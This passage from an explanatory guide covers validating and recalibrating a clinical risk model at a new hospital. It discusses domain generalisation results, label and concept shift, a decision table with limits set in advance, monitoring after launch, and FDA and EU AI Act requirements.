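Domain generalisation trains a model to use only patterns that hold at every site in the data. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using intensive care patients at one Boston hospital and treating periods of years as sites. Some methods train the network to represent patients from different periods similarly. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to learn a summary of each patient's data for which the same final classifier is best in every period. GroupDRO gives more weight to the period where the model does worst.

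The outcomes were death, long stays, ventilation and sepsis. Sepsis showed the largest shift, with the AUROC of a network trained on 2008–2010 falling by 0.090 by 2017–2019. The table shows what this means for 100 patients in the later period, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training data and method | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ordinary training | 5 | 32 |
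| 2008–2016, ordinary training | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled later patients, adversarial learning | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ordinary training | 4 | 23 |

More recent data helped, but the special training methods added little. Across all outcomes and methods, the difference in AUROC from ordinary training on the same years ranged from −0.003 to 0.050, with some methods significantly better and others significantly worse. When Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of each method, the selected settings tended to be so weak that they barely affected training. Stronger settings didn't help either.

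The failure is partly due to matching the patients at A and B, which removes a real difference in how many of them have the outcome. Suppose a network makes the two groups look identical, so that any alert flags the same share f of patients at both hospitals. At A, where 20% have the outcome, the error rate is at least the gap between f and 20%. At B, where 5% have it, the error rate is at least the gap between f and 5%. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 15 percentage points, however good the inputs are.

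The study covers one hospital over time, but Rockenschaub and colleagues found the same result between hospitals with five algorithms. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* is more optimistic about domain generalisation and credits a later study of diabetic readmissions with validating it across hospitals. However, the paper proposes a method from the same family, so its survey is not neutral. On present evidence, a team gains more from training on varied hospitals and fitting a local intercept than from using a special training method.

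### A decision table with limits fixed in advance

A team that sees the results before it sets its limits will be tempted to choose limits that the model passes. Hospital B therefore writes them down first. The ones below are invented for the example, for a test on 2,000 patients with about 100 events and an alert at a risk of 20%:

- The 95% interval for O/E lies between 0.7 and 1.4.
- The lower end of the 95% interval for the AUROC is at least 0.75.
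- At least one alert in four is correct.
- Net benefit at the 20% threshold is higher than with no alerts and higher than with an alert for everyone.

The limits also have to suit the sample size. With 100 events, no model would pass limits of 0.9 to 1.1 for O/E, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have a wider interval.

| Result at hospital B | Decision |
|---|---|
| An input is missing or wrongly mapped | Fix the data and repeat the test |
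| The model meets every limit | Use it unchanged |
| The ranking meets its limit, but calibration, alerts or net benefit don't | Repair with the smallest recalibration that works, then test on other patients |
| The ranking misses its limit, but a model refitted on B's patients or given B's context rows meets it | Rebuild with local data, then test on other patients |
| The ranking misses its limit and local refitting doesn't help | Refuse, or look for better inputs |
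| Net benefit is still no better than without alerts after repair | Refuse |
| The intervals are too wide to decide | Collect more outcomes before using the model |

#### Hospital B under label shift

If the predicted log-odds follow normal distributions, as in the sample-size table, the AUROC for the alert with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is 0.88, with an interval of about 0.84 to 0.92, which passes. The model's average predicted risk is over 14% and the true average is 5%, so O/E is about 0.35, which fails. The share of correct alerts (17%) and the net benefit (−0.0075) also fail. For this combination of results, the action in the decision table is to repair the model.

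The team takes the 5% event rate from an audit of earlier patients and corrects the predictions. The average corrected risk is 5%, so the check on the correction passes. A corrected risk of 20% corresponds to 54% on A's original scale, which means that far fewer patients trigger the alert:

| Per 1,000 patients at B | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 23 |
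| False alerts | 190 | 37 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 17% | 39% |
| Net benefit at the 20% threshold | −0.0075 | 0.014 |

In a new test on 2,000 patients, the interval for the share of alerts that are correct would be about 30% to 48%, and the interval for net benefit would be about 0.007 to 0.021. Both would pass, so B could use the corrected model.

Clinicians may object that the corrected alert misses 27 of 50 cases. If so, their real threshold is lower than 20%. The uncorrected alert goes off at a true risk of 5%. For clinicians who accept 19 false alarms per case found, its net benefit is 0.03, which is better than no alert. At a 20% threshold, the same 230 alerts do more harm than good, so clinicians need to agree on the threshold before the test.

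#### Hospital B under concept shift

With the single laboratory test and concept shift, the average corrected risk of 8.8% rules out a simple event-rate correction. The team refits the intercept and slope on local outcomes and gets risks of 15% and 1.5%, which are correct for the two groups. The alert still never goes off because no patient's risk reaches 20%. The AUROC of 0.77 (interval about 0.73 to 0.82) also misses its limit, and refitting can't improve the ranking from a single yes/no input. B rejects the model even though its risks are now perfectly calibrated.

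### What to watch after launch

The event rate is the easiest thing to monitor, since comparing average predicted risk with observed outcomes each month shows drift in calibration. Coding, billing, laboratory methods or EHR software can change suddenly, as happened in the Brazilian renal registry, so the team should repeat its input checks after each change. If the outcome definition changes, the team should test the model again. Changes in age or referral patterns usually matter less, unless the hospital starts to admit kinds of patients who were rare in the model's training data. How much monitoring a model needs also depends on the outcome it predicts. In the Boston study, predictions of sepsis and long stays worsened more over the years than predictions of death and ventilation.

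When recalibrating a model, the effect of treatment given after an alert needs the most care, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. Automatic recalibration would then lower the predicted risks, alerts would stop, and some patients would lose the treatment that had protected them. Before any recalibration after launch, someone has to check what clinicians did for the patients with high predicted risks.

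### What guidelines and regulators ask

None of the main guidelines and rules sets a minimum AUROC or calibration for a new hospital, so B has to set its own limits. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist, covers what authors should disclose, including differences between the development and evaluation data and any updating of the model. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge a study's risk of bias and whether its patients and setting match their own. According to TRIPOD-Cluster, the original TRIPOD guidance recommends measuring a model's performance in new data before updating it.

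The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its most relevant guidance, which covers the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices, is still a draft from January 2025. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the expectations as validation across representative populations and monitoring for drift after launch. An earlier FDA list made finalizing the guidance a second-tier priority. Finalizing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

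Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer can describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" and then make them without a new application each time. The manufacturer could try to include recalibration at each hospital in such a plan.

Hospitals that build their own models fit this system poorly. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

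The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a local test. Its duties on high-risk systems will cover most AI medical devices, because most need approval from an independent assessor under EU device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Commission's *Article 10* page states that datasets must reflect the characteristics of the setting where the system will be used. A provider that trained and tested its system on data from that setting can presume that it meets this requirement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, but the requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that deploys the system must monitor it and inform the provider where relevant. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

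None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act itself (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

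Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public hospitals that buy a model before August 2028 should therefore ask whether the 2030 date applies to them.

The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The duties for medical devices may change again before they apply, because a European Commission (2025) proposal to revise the device rules would also amend the AI Act's list of covered products. When EU health ministers met in September 2026, the German testing association TÜV-Verband was still warning against removing medical devices from the Act (press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).
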